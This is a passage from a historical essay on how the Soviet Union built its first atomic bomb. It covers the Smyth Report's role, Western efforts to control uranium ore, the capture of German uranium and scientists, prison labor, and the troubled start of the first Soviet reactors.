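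Any engineer on the Soviet project could read the report, since even prisoners could. Gordin said in a talk at the Carnegie Council, a foreign-policy institute in New York, that the few people cleared to see the intelligence had to sign a promise not to pass it on. The project was about to take on large numbers of engineers and factory managers who would never get that clearance. The Smyth Report described the kinds of plants they were building and the order of the processes. It was more useful as an introduction for people new to the subject than as the basic factory workers' manual Gordin compares it to, because nobody could have built a diffusion barrier from it.

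Kurchatov probably benefited as well, because he could now attribute many of the stolen ideas to an American book instead of his own intuition.

### The sentence about reactor poisoning

The most famous passage in the report concerns a problem that almost stopped the Hanford reactors. When uranium-235 splits, some of the fragments are iodine-135 or soon decay into it, and over several hours the iodine decays into xenon-135. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons about four thousand times as readily as uranium-235 does. As xenon builds up, it takes neutrons from the chain reaction until *k* falls below 1 and the reactor shuts down. Reactor engineers call this poisoning. The xenon then decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, until the reactor can be restarted, but new xenon builds up and shuts it down again.

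This happened to the first Hanford reactor in September 1944. Du Pont, the company that built it, had left room for about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling them with uranium raised *k* enough to overcome the xenon. Smaller reactors running at low power had not revealed the problem because they produced too little xenon for anyone to notice. A rival could therefore have built an expensive production reactor with no room for the extra uranium it would need.

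In the first printing of August 1945, Smyth wrote that an unforeseen poisoning effect "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" ("pile" was the wartime word for a reactor). Groves had considered this a borderline secret. The censors removed the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September, but left the surrounding explanation of poisoning in place.

The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet their version includes the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one technically trained person in the Soviet Union had studied the report closely. Ord goes further and says the Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and that the deletion alerted them to the importance of poisoning.

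The sentence said that poisoning had nearly stopped Hanford, so an engineer would have seen that it was important even without the deletion. The deletion would certainly have looked suspicious too. Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee newspaper, quotes Gordin's remark that knowing a fact is off limits can be as valuable as knowing the fact. The engineer would still have had to identify xenon as the poison and find out how strongly it absorbs neutrons. Smyth had given neither, so in 1962 he could still list xenon among the secrets his report had kept. It is unclear how much the warning influenced the design of the Soviet production reactor.

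### The report compared with the spies

Gordin said in his talk that most of what the Soviets needed was publicly available, with the important exception that a plutonium bomb requires implosion. He thought that without spies, building the bomb would probably have taken them "not much longer". Ord thinks the Smyth Report would have been a great help to most countries but was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because it mainly confirmed what their spies had sent. Much of this disagreement arises because Gordin and Ord have different Soviet readers in mind.

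Kurchatov learned the least from the report, because he had known about natural-uranium reactors and plutonium since 1943. But it was still useful to him as confirmation, because his superiors suspected that the intelligence from their spies was a trap. The US government might have planted false papers on a spy, but it could hardly have put false physics in a book that thousands of its own scientists would read.

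Khariton and the other bomb designers needed information about implosion, which only the spies could supply. Gordin understates how much they supplied. He says Fuchs and Hall provided the basic idea with no dimensions or formulas, which is hard to reconcile with Khariton's admission that RDS-1 was a copy. The Smyth Report was most valuable to engineers and managers, because they had no access to intelligence and almost everything in the report was new to them.

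Gordin may also have undervalued the intelligence of 1943 because of a technical mistake. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who reviewed Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* for American Scientist (2010), noticed that Gordin seemed to think production reactors needed enriched uranium. Someone who believed that would see less value in the spies' report that natural uranium was enough.

The report and the intelligence also covered much of the same material, so losing either one would have delayed the Soviets less than its contents suggest. Without the Smyth Report, Kurchatov could have had a small group write a secret handbook from the stolen papers and disguise where the information came from. That might have taken a few months, during which the engineers could have started work that did not depend on the handbook. The report could not have replaced the spies so easily, because it came later and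 left out implosion. Ord seems closer to the truth about how much time the report saved, although Gordin is right that many more people could use it.

Smyth thought nobody could work out how much other countries owed to American publications or to spying. He suspected that neither had made much difference compared with knowing the basic principles and that a bomb would work. He cited the Soviet Union's very quick development of a hydrogen bomb, although the United States had released no official information about one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because by then the Soviets had reactors, trained staff and a working fission bomb. Barton Bernstein, a historian in the discussion by Schweber and colleagues, also considers the report's effect on the Soviet timetable unclear, because important parts of the Soviet record remain secret.

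### What Hiroshima revealed

Before August 1945 the Soviets had only indirect evidence that a bomb was possible. In 1942 Flyorov noticed that no one had responded to one of his articles in the American journals, and that they seemed to have stopped publishing nuclear physics. Schweber and colleagues recount that he took this "stamp of silence" as a sign of intense secret work. He was right, but the silence was evidence only that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. According to Gordin, the Americans did not know until about 1943 whether one was possible.

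This uncertainty made governments reluctant to pay. Suppose a government values a bomb at *V* and believes a program costing *C* has a probability *p* of success. On average, the program is worth the money only if *pV* is greater than *C*. The bomb therefore has to be worth more than ten times the program's cost if *p* is one in ten, but only more than the cost itself if success is certain.

The cost was uncertain too, and a government that spent too little would end up with nothing. Ord compares the situation to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets the prize. Hiroshima raised *p* almost to 1. When Truman announced the bombing, he said the United States had spent two billion dollars, which gave other governments a rough idea of *C*.

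Ord believes this knowledge changed Soviet policy. Intelligence about foreign work had led to only a modest program in 1942, but Stalin ordered a crash program after the destruction of Hiroshima, which, unlike a spy's report, could not have been faked.

But Hiroshima also made Stalin want a bomb much more. Von Hippel quotes his reported words to the leaders of the Soviet project: "Hiroshima has shaken the whole world. The balance has been destroyed." Stalin was talking about power, not about whether a bomb was feasible. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, expected this reaction. In September 1945 he warned Truman that the Soviets would probably begin "feverish activity" to build their own bomb unless they were invited into a partnership. Both *p* and *V* rose on the same day, so we can't tell from the crash program how much each contributed to Stalin's decision.

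Kurchatov had been convinced since 1942 that a bomb was feasible, so proof mattered less to him than the money and labor he got once Stalin changed his mind. If the United States had tested its bomb in secret and never used it, Stalin would still have heard about the test from his spies, but he might have hesitated, as he had over their earlier reports. The Soviet Union had none of the plants it needed in August 1945, so a delay in starting construction could have delayed the first Soviet bomb by nearly as much, unless a shortage of uranium would have held up the reactors anyway.

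## Uranium: the Western attempt to control the ore and how the Soviets got around it

In May 1945, Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tonnes of uranium oxide, far short of the 100 tonnes of uranium he had asked for. His first reactor would need 46 tonnes and the first production reactor another 150, so he could make little use of a complete set of American blueprints until he had more ore. For almost a year, the United States and Britain had been buying up the world's best uranium, partly to keep it from the Soviet Union.

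### The Combined Development Trust

Groves needed uranium ore for the Manhattan Project and wanted to deny it to other countries, especially the Soviet Union, so he had to find out where it was. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes his secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents and collected information on more than fifty countries.

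In June 1944 the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy ore and mineral rights. He kept its money in a special account outside the usual audits. According to *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, he deposited $37.5 million there before he resigned in 1947. That was about 2% of what the Manhattan Project had spent by the end of 1945, so trying to corner the uranium market was cheap compared with building the bomb.

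Most of the rich ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. The Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of Congolese ore in 1944, and the next year it persuaded Belgium to give it exclusive rights to the mine's output. Brazil and the Netherlands also agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviets. Thorium mattered because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, another possible bomb material.

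Even the British had to wait for their share of the ore. According to State Department records, they pointed out that American wartime weapons would use it up and leave Britain with no reserve. The two governments agreed that the Trust would hold any surplus and that they would review later allocations.

In December 1945, Groves told Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, that the Combined Development Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium (Groves 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*). The Nuclear Museum restates this as 97% of the world's uranium ore, a much bigger claim. Ord puts the American and British share of high-grade ore at about 90% by the end of the war.

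Groves's figures for poorer ore were less favorable to the Trust. He placed 60% of the large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined at a profit in the British Empire, all in South Africa, and the rest in Sweden. He also considered deposits that a country might develop in ten or more years if it ignored the cost. He estimated that the Trust's nations held only 35% of these, and that the Soviet Union and Argentina held the other 65%.

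Groves told Patterson that total control was impossible. He expected the Trust to keep its lead because Soviet ore was "far inferior" and would probably be unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Those costs would have deterred a mining company, but Stalin was willing to disregard them. Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tonnes of uranium and thorium, but the Soviets already had about three times as much when he wrote that.

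They also knew some of what he was doing. Donald Maclean, another of the Cambridge Five, was first secretary at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, and some of the Trust's information reached Stalin through him.

### The search in Germany

The Western allies tried to get the uranium out of Germany before the Red Army arrived. American troops removed about 1,200 tonnes of ore, most of the German stock, from a salt mine near Stassfurt, in what was due to become the Soviet zone. American aircraft bombed the plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, where the Auer company had processed uranium for the German atomic program. Lowenhaupt counts this raid among the measures to stop German nuclear capability from spreading in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA history.

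The Soviets began their own search late but put great effort into it. The fullest account is *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000) by Pavel Oleynikov, a physicist at a Russian weapons laboratory. It dates the decision to 23 March 1945, when Beria proposed to Stalin that special teams look for German atomic technology and the people who had made it. Beria put his deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin in charge. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany, so many that Oleynikov thinks work in Moscow must have almost stopped for two months.

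An advance party in Vienna found nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal and learned which companies had probably been producing it. The main group reached Berlin on 3 May. At Oranienburg, despite the bombing, a Soviet team found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide, along with technical specifications and descriptions of how Auer had processed it.

Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, who later ran the Soviet work on gaseous diffusion, had already left to look for uranium themselves. At a Berlin factory that had made gas masks during the war, a bookkeeper directed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of it, but the two men could not tell where it had gone. In Potsdam they learned who headed the company's Belgian office and had Soviet military counterintelligence arrest him.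 He admitted that the uranium existed but refused to say where it was. After a night of interrogation he named a town, Neustadt.

Germany has about twenty towns called Neustadt, ten of which were in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success. In the tenth, Neustadt-Glewe, they searched the warehouse of a tannery and saw only barrels of lead. They were ready to give up when the chief engineer mentioned that another company had left some goods in the barrels next to them. These held more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide.

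In 1946 Kurchatov put the total haul at 300 tonnes of oxide and other uranium compounds. Oleynikov says this agrees with the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt-Glewe, but those two total only a little over 200 tonnes. Smaller finds may account for the rest, or Neustadt-Glewe may have held much more than 100 tonnes. Some of Germany's uranium had come from the Belgian Congo, so the Soviet project probably started partly on ore from the same mine that the Trust had worked to secure.

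The Soviets had hardly any other way to get uranium abroad. In 1943 they had ordered some from the United States under Lend-Lease. Groves let the order through because refusing would have given them a hint of the American program, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviets received 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds, less than 1% of what their first reactor would hold.

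### The mines

The captured oxide could start a reactor or two, but the Soviets needed mines to keep a weapons program running, because a production reactor needs fresh fuel each time its operators take out the old.

The best ore within Soviet reach was in the Ore Mountains, along the border between Czechoslovakia and Saxony, which was in the Soviet zone of Germany. Jáchymov, also known by its German name, Joachimsthal, was an old mining town on the Czech side. On the German side, the Soviets ran the mines through a company called Wismut. Oleynikov says that these mines had much richer ore than the Soviet Union's own mines and produced far more uranium.

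Lowenhaupt reports that in 1946 the British learned that a ten-tonne freight car of ore left the Jáchymov area every ten days for the uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. That comes to 365 tonnes of ore a year. Even if the ore had been very rich, at 10 percent uranium, a year's deliveries would have contained only about 37 tonnes of uranium, less than the first reactor needed.

The Soviet Union had been slow to look for uranium. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the Soviet bomb back to a little-known radium mine in Central Asia, discovered at the end of the nineteenth century. After the war, geologists found promising deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan, but these were so remote that building the roads and works needed to exploit them took years. Mills for crushing ore were also scarce, and the atomic project had to compete for captured German ones with the construction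 ministry, which wanted them for making cement.

Much of the labor was forced. In December 1944 the government had transferred uranium mining to the NKVD, Beria's secret police, whose directorate for mining and metallurgy ran prison camps. Zavenyagin had made his name at Norilsk, an Arctic nickel combine built and worked by convicts, a great many of whom died there. A government that could send prisoners to a remote deposit, and did not much care how many survived, could mine ore that no company would have. Groves had allowed for this in his letter, but only as an unlikely exception.

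By 1948 the mines were producing enough uranium for industrial-scale enrichment, according to the Nuclear Museum, but Soviet officials kept looking at very poor sources. In 1950 Nikolaus Riehl, the German chemist who had helped them make uranium metal, turned down their offer of a job extracting uranium from Estonian shale.

### From ore to reactor metal

Natural uranium can only just sustain a chain reaction in graphite, so reactor fuel has to be extremely pure. Boron, for instance, absorbs slow neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil the fuel. Most of the work of making the fuel goes into removing impurities and then keeping new ones out.

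Chemists start by dissolving the crushed ore or concentrate in nitric acid, which turns the uranium into uranyl nitrate. They purify this compound and heat it to produce an oxide. Next they react the oxide, or a fluoride made from it, with metallic calcium. The calcium takes the oxygen or fluorine and leaves uranium metal:

UO₂ + 2Ca → U + 2CaO

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Making a tonne of uranium metal takes at least a third of a tonne of very pure calcium. Workers then melt the metal in a vacuum furnace, because hot uranium burns in air, and cast it into blocks for the reactor.

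In autumn 1944 Soviet chemists made their first kilogram of uranium metal. The reactors would need nearly 200 tonnes. Riehl, Auer's chief scientist, was one of the few people outside the United States and Britain who had made the metal in bulk. He was born in St Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian, but he did not want to work for the Soviets, so near the end of the war he moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping the British or Americans would get there first. In mid-May, Flyorov and another physicist, Lev Artsimovich, arrived in the uniforms of NKVD colonels and asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions. By his own account, the stay lasted 10 years.

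While Riehl was in Berlin, Soviet soldiers stripped Auer's factories of everything they could move. He flew to Moscow in June with his family and some of his staff. After Hiroshima, the Soviets hurriedly chose an old munitions works at Elektrostal for the uranium plant, and almost all its first equipment came from Germany. Riehl recalled that Zavenyagin once asked the Russian workmen where each piece had come from, and they answered Germany every time.

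Riehl had only 14 German specialists at Elektrostal, and they began with the methods they had used at Auer. Purification was slow because they had to crystallize the uranium compound again and again. Riehl found a better way in the Russian translation of the Smyth Report, which mentioned that the Americans used ether. Uranyl nitrate dissolves in ether, while most impurities stay behind in the water. His colleagues Günther Wirths and Herbert Thieme worked out the details, ordered ceramic equipment from a factory in Thuringia, and had the process ready by June 1946. This is probably the clearest case of the Smyth Report helping the Soviet engineers, because Riehl had no access to the intelligence and says he got the idea from the report.

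The plant also changed from oxide to uranium tetrafluoride for the reaction with calcium. The calcium fluoride that forms melts and separates from the metal, which leaves a solid lump of uranium instead of a powder. A Soviet scientist had suggested the change without saying where the idea came from, and Riehl assumed it came from spies. Other accounts say a Soviet institute had tried the method in 1944. Wirths and the plant's Soviet chief engineer got it working, and it became the standard process in 1947. By then the plant had also replaced its German vacuum furnace with a better Soviet one.

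In November 1946 the metal turned out to contain nearly 100 times the permitted amount of boron. Investigators blamed a Moscow factory for supplying badly treated graphite for the casting molds. Riehl thought the boron came from the German oxide. He remembered that Auer had stored it in a shed that had previously held boric acid, and that NKVD officers had scraped every bit of it off the floor, along with the dirt. Whichever explanation is right, Riehl's makes sense only if Elektrostal was still using the German oxide a year and a half after the war.

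By late 1946 the plant was making about three tonnes of uranium metal a week. After the 1949 test, Riehl and the plant's director were the only people at Elektrostal to become Heroes of Socialist Labor. The Soviets had other good chemists and a workforce at the plant that grew to nearly 10,000, so they would eventually have managed without him. But in 1945 they had no experience of making uranium in bulk, and Riehl probably saved them some months by bringing a working process and the machines to run it.

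### The other German specialists

According to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, the Soviets took German scientists because they had too few scientists and laboratories of their own. Some went willingly. Gustav Hertz, who had won a Nobel Prize and had separated neon isotopes by diffusion in 1932, thought he would be more appreciated in the Soviet Union than in the United States. Others wanted food and a salary, or did not dare refuse.

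Most of them worked on separating isotopes. At a meeting in August 1945, Beria told Manfred von Ardenne, who had run a private physics laboratory in Berlin, that his new institute must build the atomic bomb. Von Ardenne realized that anyone who built it would never be allowed to go home. He suggested that his institute enrich uranium while the Russians built the bomb, and the Soviet officials agreed after half an hour's discussion. He and Hertz each got an institute in a former sanatorium near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea.

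Their work on uranium came too late to affect RDS-1, which used plutonium anyway. Serious research at Sukhumi began only at the end of 1945. In October 1948 the Soviets called Hertz and two colleagues to their first gaseous diffusion plant, which was taking in uranium gas but yielding no product. The Germans helped solve the problem, which was mainly corrosion, but the plant still could not enrich uranium beyond 75%, and the bomb designers wanted 90%. German designs for better porous barriers went into the next generation of machines. Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe developed a light, fast centrifuge that later transformed uranium enrichment around the world, but the first Soviet prototype centrifuge plant did not open until 1957.

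Other German projects achieved less. Max Vollmer's group designed a heavy-water plant that started up in 1952. Dirty ammonia caused it to fill with foam, and it never ran properly. Heinz Pose's group worked on reactors with a beryllium moderator, which turned out to absorb about as many neutrons as it released.

The Soviet prizes follow the same pattern. Riehl, Wirths and Thieme received theirs in 1949, after the plutonium bomb, while Hertz and his colleagues received theirs in 1951, when the Soviets tested a bomb containing enriched uranium. Steenbeck himself called the idea that Germans had designed the Soviet bomb "nonsense".

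German equipment had a wider influence. Soviet laboratories in 1945 were so poorly equipped that scientists borrowed a simple electric meter from one another for a day or two at a time. With captured instruments, oscilloscopes and calculating machines, they could begin proper experiments. One physicist recalled that his colleagues built the measuring instruments for the first test mainly from captured radio parts, and the control board at the test site contained 200 relays from a factory that had made V-2 missiles. It is hard to estimate how many months this equipment saved, but it did reach the people building RDS-1.

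### Whether the captured uranium saved a year

Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the German uranium had saved about a year, which is now the usual estimate. Ord, following Rhodes, takes this to mean that the first plutonium reactor started a year earlier than it would have otherwise. Kurchatov was less specific in his 1946 report, where he wrote that the find "substantially changed the situation" for the graphite reactor and every other installation that needed uranium.

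The common oxide, U₃O₈, is about 85% uranium by weight, so 300 tonnes contain roughly 254 tonnes of uranium. The table starts from the seven tonnes of oxide the Soviets had in May 1945 and subtracts the fuel for F-1, the small research reactor in Moscow, and for reactor A, the first production reactor, in the Urals. Because Kurchatov's total is larger than the two known finds, the last column shows what would have remained if the Soviets had captured only 200 tonnes. The figures count all the compounds as U₃O₈ and exclude processing losses and new ore.

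| Date | Event | Uranium added or used (tonnes) | Left, with 300 tonnes captured | Left, with 200 tonnes captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1945 | Stock in hand | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Summer 1945 | German finds | +254 or +170 | 260 | 176 |
| December 1946 | F-1 starts | −46 | 214 | 130 |
| June 1948 | Reactor A starts | −150 | 64 | 20 short |

If Kurchatov's figure is right, the captured uranium was enough for both reactors, as Oleynikov concludes. If the lower figure is right, it was enough for F-1 and most of reactor A. Without the captured uranium, Kurchatov had about an eighth of what F-1 needed.

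The dates at Elektrostal suggest that without the oxide, F-1 would have started in the second half of 1947, six months to a year late. The plant opened its workshop for rich imported ore in the first half of that year, and a plant in Ukraine began to process poorer Soviet ore the same year. At three tonnes a week, Elektrostal would have taken about fifteen weeks to make the 46 tonnes of metal for F-1. The Soviets might have opened the ore workshop sooner if they had had no oxide, but they would also have needed enough ore to supply it.

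The effect on reactor A is less certain. At the same three tonnes a week, Elektrostal could have made the reactor's 150 tonnes of fuel by the end of 1947, six months before it started. A year's delay to F-1 might therefore have delayed the bomb by less than a year. But the mines would have had to supply nearly 200 tonnes for both reactors by 1948, and Jáchymov's deliveries in 1946 were far below that rate. The length of the delay would have depended on how fast the Soviets could expand the mines in Saxony and Central Asia. Kurchatov's estimate of a year looks about right and may be a little low.

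Oleynikov himself goes much further and says that German resources saved the Soviets up to five years. He counts equipment and expertise as well as uranium, but he doesn't show how he arrived at the number, which is hard to reconcile with mines that could support an industrial program by 1948.

### What the denial policy achieved

The Soviet uranium shortage delayed the bomb, but the Trust caused only part of that shortage. When the Trust began work in June 1944, Kurchatov had already been short of uranium for more than a year, because his country had hardly any mines and was fighting a war for survival. The Trust kept the Soviets from solving the problem after the war by buying Congolese ore, so they had to open new mines in difficult places and use lower-grade ore, which took time and money.

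Seizing the ore at Stassfurt probably delayed the first Soviet test less than the amount of ore suggests. Once the Soviets had 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds from elsewhere in Germany, they were limited by how fast they could turn it into pure metal. The Stassfurt ore would have been more useful later, when they wanted fuel for more reactors.

Controlling nearly all of the world's uranium production did not help much, because a first bomb needs so little uranium. The Soviets could load two reactors with about 200 tonnes, and they found more than that in a bombed factory, a tannery and a few other places. After that, they mined ore at home and in countries they occupied or dominated. Low-grade ore is so common that, as Ord points out, nobody could have controlled it for long. If Western forces had removed the uranium from Oranienburg and Neustadt-Glewe as well as Stassfurt,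 they might have gained about another year before the mines made up the shortfall.

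## The Soviet crash program: from the decree of August 1945 to the test

In the summer of 1945 Stalin had good intelligence on the American bomb and enough captured uranium to fuel at least a first reactor, but almost none of the industrial plant needed to make a bomb. The State Defense Committee (1945), the war cabinet he chaired, started the effort to build that plant with a decree on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

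### The Special Committee

The decree created a Special Committee of nine men to run everything connected with uranium, from prospecting to the bomb. Beria chaired it. Its members included Georgy Malenkov, who controlled the Communist Party's staff and had overseen aircraft production during the war, and Nikolai Voznesensky, who headed Gosplan, the state planning agency. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. Under the committee, a First Main Directorate managed the laboratories, mines and factories. Boris Vannikov, until then the minister for munitions, headed the directorate.

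The Special Committee could give orders to any ministry, and when it needed a government decision it went straight to Stalin. Nobody outside could interfere with the directorate's work, or ask about it, without permission. The national budget listed the directorate's costs as special expenditures, and the directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, which makes the total cost of the bomb hard to work out. Beria also took charge of all intelligence work on atomic bombs. He already ran the secret police and its labor camps, so he now received the stolen papers, gave orders to the factories and supplied prisoners to build them.

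These powers mattered more than a large budget, because Soviet factories delivered their output to the customers listed in the state plan. A project with plenty of roubles but no place in the plan could buy very little. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Shamberg (2001), an economist who had worked in that system, describes ministers reporting regularly to the Special Committee on how well their industries were meeting its demands, knowing that it would accept no excuses.

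Kapitsa thought the wrong people were in charge. In November 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was energetic and quick to see what mattered, but compared him to a conductor who waved his baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa wanted leading scientists to work beside the officials and make sure their decisions were scientifically sound. He asked to leave the committee, and Stalin let him leave in December. The following August he also lost his position as head of his institute, but he was not imprisoned.

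The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, whom Kovalchuk and colleagues quote, got the opposite impression from the committee's minutes. In his reading, Kurchatov said what needed doing and Beria turned it into state orders. Unlike Velikhov, Kapitsa had sat in the meetings, but he left after four months. Kurchatov got his way on the type of reactor, the choice that did most to set the date of the bomb.

### Stalin's instructions

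Stalin met Kurchatov on the evening of 25 January 1946, with Beria and Molotov present. Kurchatov (1946), in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, recorded that they talked for about an hour and that Stalin called small-scale work a waste of time. Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale", without looking for the cheapest methods, and wanted to make more use of German people, equipment and factories. He said that scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived, and that even after the war the state could afford to give several thousand of them a very good life, with country houses and cars. They also discussed doubts about whether certain physicists were really working for their country.

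In one line of the notes, at least in translation, Stalin says that the work need not be quick. That is hard to reconcile with the deadlines he set. According to the Nuclear Museum, he ordered Kurchatov to produce a bomb by 1948.

Colonel B. N. Chirkov, who ran the uranium mines in Central Asia, recalled Stalin explaining why the bomb was urgent. Stalin supposedly told him that the Americans expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 15 years, but that the Americans would have enough bombs to dictate terms within about five, so the Soviet bomb had to be ready by then. Shamberg admires the accuracy of this forecast. But Chirkov dated the conversation to his appointment, which was in May 1945, and quoted Stalin as saying that the Americans already had a few bombs. They had none until July, so Chirkov either misdated the conversation or embellished it later.

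### First claim on food, factories and labor

*Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (June 1946) shows the priority given to one part of the project, Khariton's weapons laboratory at Sarov. It set aside 30 million roubles for the first buildings and let construction start without approved plans or cost estimates, with the builders paid according to the bills they submitted. It also let the interior ministry take up to 100 square kilometres of a nature reserve for the site.

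The ministers also specified the laboratory's provisions in surprising detail. They assigned it three aircraft, 25 motor vehicles from a reserve stock, 1,200 metres of carpet and a railway carriage that its director could attach to any passenger train. They also allotted the laboratory up to 5,000 technical books and 5,000 dollars for foreign books and journals. Staff sent to Sarov got raises of 75 to 100%, and the trade ministry had to provide scientists, engineers and administrators with three meals a day. The harvest failed that summer, and many people elsewhere in the country starved over the following winter.

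The project took over existing industry wherever it could. In September 1945 the committee's technical council asked for 20 more research institutes to join. The Moscow Electrode Plant replaced all its equipment to make graphite pure enough for a reactor. In 1946 Vannikov also became minister of agricultural machinery, because that ministry had inherited the wartime munitions factories. Its institutes worked on the bomb's detonators and explosives, which were code-named "spark plugs" and "diesel fuel" in a resolution.

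Prisoners did much of the building. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, says the first 10,000 reached Chelyabinsk-40, the closed settlement in the Urals where the plutonium complex was built, in July 1946, and that the camp there held 20,376 by the end of 1947. The complex had about 45,000 construction workers in 1948. Shamberg says most were prisoners. Medvedev's figures suggest that prisoners may have been a little under half, with soldiers making up much of the rest, but he sees no real difference between the two groups. Many of the soldiers had been prisoners of war in Germany or had lived under German occupation, so the army distrusted them, and the interior ministry commanded them just as it did the convicts. One soldier, Anatoly Vyshimirsky, recalled that they were all "people of the second class".

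Conditions were no better at the gaseous diffusion plant north of Chelyabinsk-40, where 7,000 prisoners worked. They lived in wooden barracks of about 150 men each and did nearly everything by hand until machines began to arrive in 1947. A prisoner who beat his daily quota by enough could have the day count as three days of his sentence.

In 1948 an amnesty freed 2,292 prisoners who had been building Sarov, but the ministry would not let them leave because they knew where the weapons laboratory was. Some said openly that they had served their time and did not want to go on living in a prison. In December the ministry ordered 2,000 freed prisoners from Sarov to a special camp in the Magadan region, on the Pacific side of Siberia.

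Soviet manpower grew from at most a thousand people in early 1945 to roughly the American level. According to Medvedev, nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war were in the uranium mines of Saxony and Czechoslovakia in 1948. The Central Asian mining company employed 18,000 people by 1950. Adding the builders of Chelyabinsk-40 and the prisoners at the diffusion plant brings the total to about 120,000, close to the Manhattan Project's peak of 125,000. The comparison is rough, because more than half the Soviet total worked in mining, while the United States had bought much of its ore from the Congo.

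### The first reactor

Kurchatov had to choose between graphite and heavy water as the moderator for his reactors. Abram Alikhanov argued for heavy water, which needed far less uranium. Kurchatov preferred graphite because the Soviet Union could make it sooner. As Kovalchuk and colleagues recount, studies of what industry could supply suggested that graphite reactors would produce plutonium a year earlier. Kurchatov was probably right, since Alikhanov's first experimental heavy-water reactor was not ready until April 1949, four months before the bomb test.

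The experimental graphite reactor, F-1, was built at Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow. In the summer of 1946 his staff tested uranium and graphite in a large army tent to find out whether the materials were pure enough and what spacing of the uranium would best keep a chain reaction going. Between August and November they assembled four partial models of the reactor, each larger than the last, and took each apart after measuring it.

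Kurchatov's team started the fifth and final assembly on 15 November. It was a sphere of graphite blocks with uranium spaced through it, 62 layers high, in a pit that shielded the staff from radiation. It held 30,642 pieces of uranium and at least 400 tonnes of graphite. The team laid the last layer on the afternoon of 25 December. Kurchatov sat at the controls and slowly withdrew the rods of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. At six in the evening the chain reaction became self-sustaining, and he let the power rise to a few tens of watts. Beria came to see it the next day.

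F-1 made far too little plutonium for a bomb. Scientists used it mainly to measure how a lattice of Soviet uranium and graphite behaved, to test materials under radiation and to give chemists small samples of plutonium. Kurchatov had started on the production reactor before F-1 was finished. In December 1945 he chose a site by a lake that could supply cooling water, and by March 1946 he had the reactor's chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, at work. Dollezhal came from an institute that designed machinery for chemical plants.

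### The production reactor and its failures

The production reactor, reactor A, reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948. It worked on the same principle as F-1 but produced over a million times as much heat, and most of its problems came from the heat and the water that carried it away.

The fuel consisted of uranium slugs sealed in thin aluminium and stacked in channels that ran through the graphite. Cooling water flowed through each channel between the slugs and an aluminium lining. If the aluminium around a slug corroded or split, the hot uranium reacted with the water and swelled. The swollen slug restricted the flow of water, which made the slug hotter still, and it could jam in the channel or melt. A hole in the lining let water soak into the graphite. Ordinary water absorbs neutrons, so this could stop the chain reaction.

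According to the encyclopedia article *A-1 (nuclear reactor)*, some of reactor A's fuel melted in June 1948, the month the reactor started, and set the graphite on fire. More fuel melted in July. After further leaks and damage that autumn, the managers shut the reactor down in January 1949 and had its fuel removed. Many fuel slugs had corroded or partly melted, and some had fused to the graphite. The reactor started again at the end of March. Kovalchuk and colleagues, in their account for the anniversary of the Soviet victory, go from the startup to the next plant without mentioning the shutdown.

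Replacing the whole load of 150 tonnes of uranium would have taken almost a year at the rate Elektrostal had been making metal in late 1946, so the crews had to save what they could from a reactor that had been running for five months.

The removed fuel's radioactivity was measured in megacuries, or millions of curies. If the whole load of 150,000 kilograms had held only one megacurie, each kilogram of uranium would have held about seven curies. By a rough calculation that ignores the radiation the uranium itself absorbs, a worker standing a metre from a single unshielded kilogram could have received around three rem an hour. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a few hundred rem at once can kill.) He would have reached five rem, the annual limit for an American nuclear worker today, in less than two hours. After five months of operation, the load's true radioactivity was probably many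 times higher than one megacurie.

The chemical plant was also dangerous. It dissolved the reactor's fuel in acid, so a leaking pipe could contaminate a whole room. The plant ran its liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers downstream drew their water. Doctors later diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in many people who had worked at Chelyabinsk-40 in its first years.

### Why a 70-day job took fourteen months

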